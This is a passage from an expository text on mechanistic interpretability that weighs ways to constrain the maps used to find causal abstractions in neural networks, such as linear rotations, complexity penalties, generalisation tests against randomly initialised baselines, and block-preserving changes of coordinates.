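Allowing only linear maps rules out the construction in the proof. This restriction assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly, which is not always true. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence encode a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

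Linear maps therefore seem a sensible default for language models, although failing to find an algorithm with them is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps because rotations tracked the progress of training well, but they admit they can't justify this formally. In some cases a rotation scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task.

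A second proposal is to allow any map but penalise complex ones. Researchers proposed similar measures for probes, such as testing how well a probe can memorise random labels or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on one. A penalty assumes that networks use simple encodings and that researchers can agree on what "simple" means. The training results for Pythia suggest that plotting accuracy against complexity would be informative for maps too, because the one-layer map distinguished the trained model from the untrained one and the eight-layer map did not. A random network provides the baseline, as it does for saliency maps.

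Testing the map on new inputs shows whether it has just memorised its examples. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100%, and the rotation did reasonably well.

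However, this test relies on the map being unable to learn the algorithm's computation in a general form. In the task with two pairs of vectors, the test inputs were new random vectors, yet flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% on randomly initialised networks. The maps had presumably learned to compare vectors themselves, which also works on new vectors. Testing on new inputs is therefore most informative when researchers run the same test on a randomly initialised network.

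The most recent proposal concerns concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. Two training runs may store the same concept in blocks with different internal coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that an abstraction always survives such a change if the change only rearranges information within each block and then moves coordinates to new positions, provided the researcher tracks where each block went. Any other change breaks at least one possible abstraction, though it may preserve others.

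Suppose two binary units $x_1$ and $x_2$ each hold one concept, and we switch to the coordinates $y_1=x_1\oplus x_2$ and $y_2=x_2$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value, and reading the first concept requires both coordinates. The map in the triviality theorem mixes coordinates far more thoroughly, so fixing the blocks in advance would normally exclude it.

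But Zaghw and colleagues assume that the researcher already has the right blocks and an exact abstraction built on them, which the other proposals are meant to find. Their experiment used artificial data and autoencoders whose structure matched how the data was generated. They transferred edits of single concepts from one autoencoder to four others, with errors of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstructions. They excluded six more autoencoders that reconstructed the data too poorly. They also used labelled examples to identify which block held which concept.
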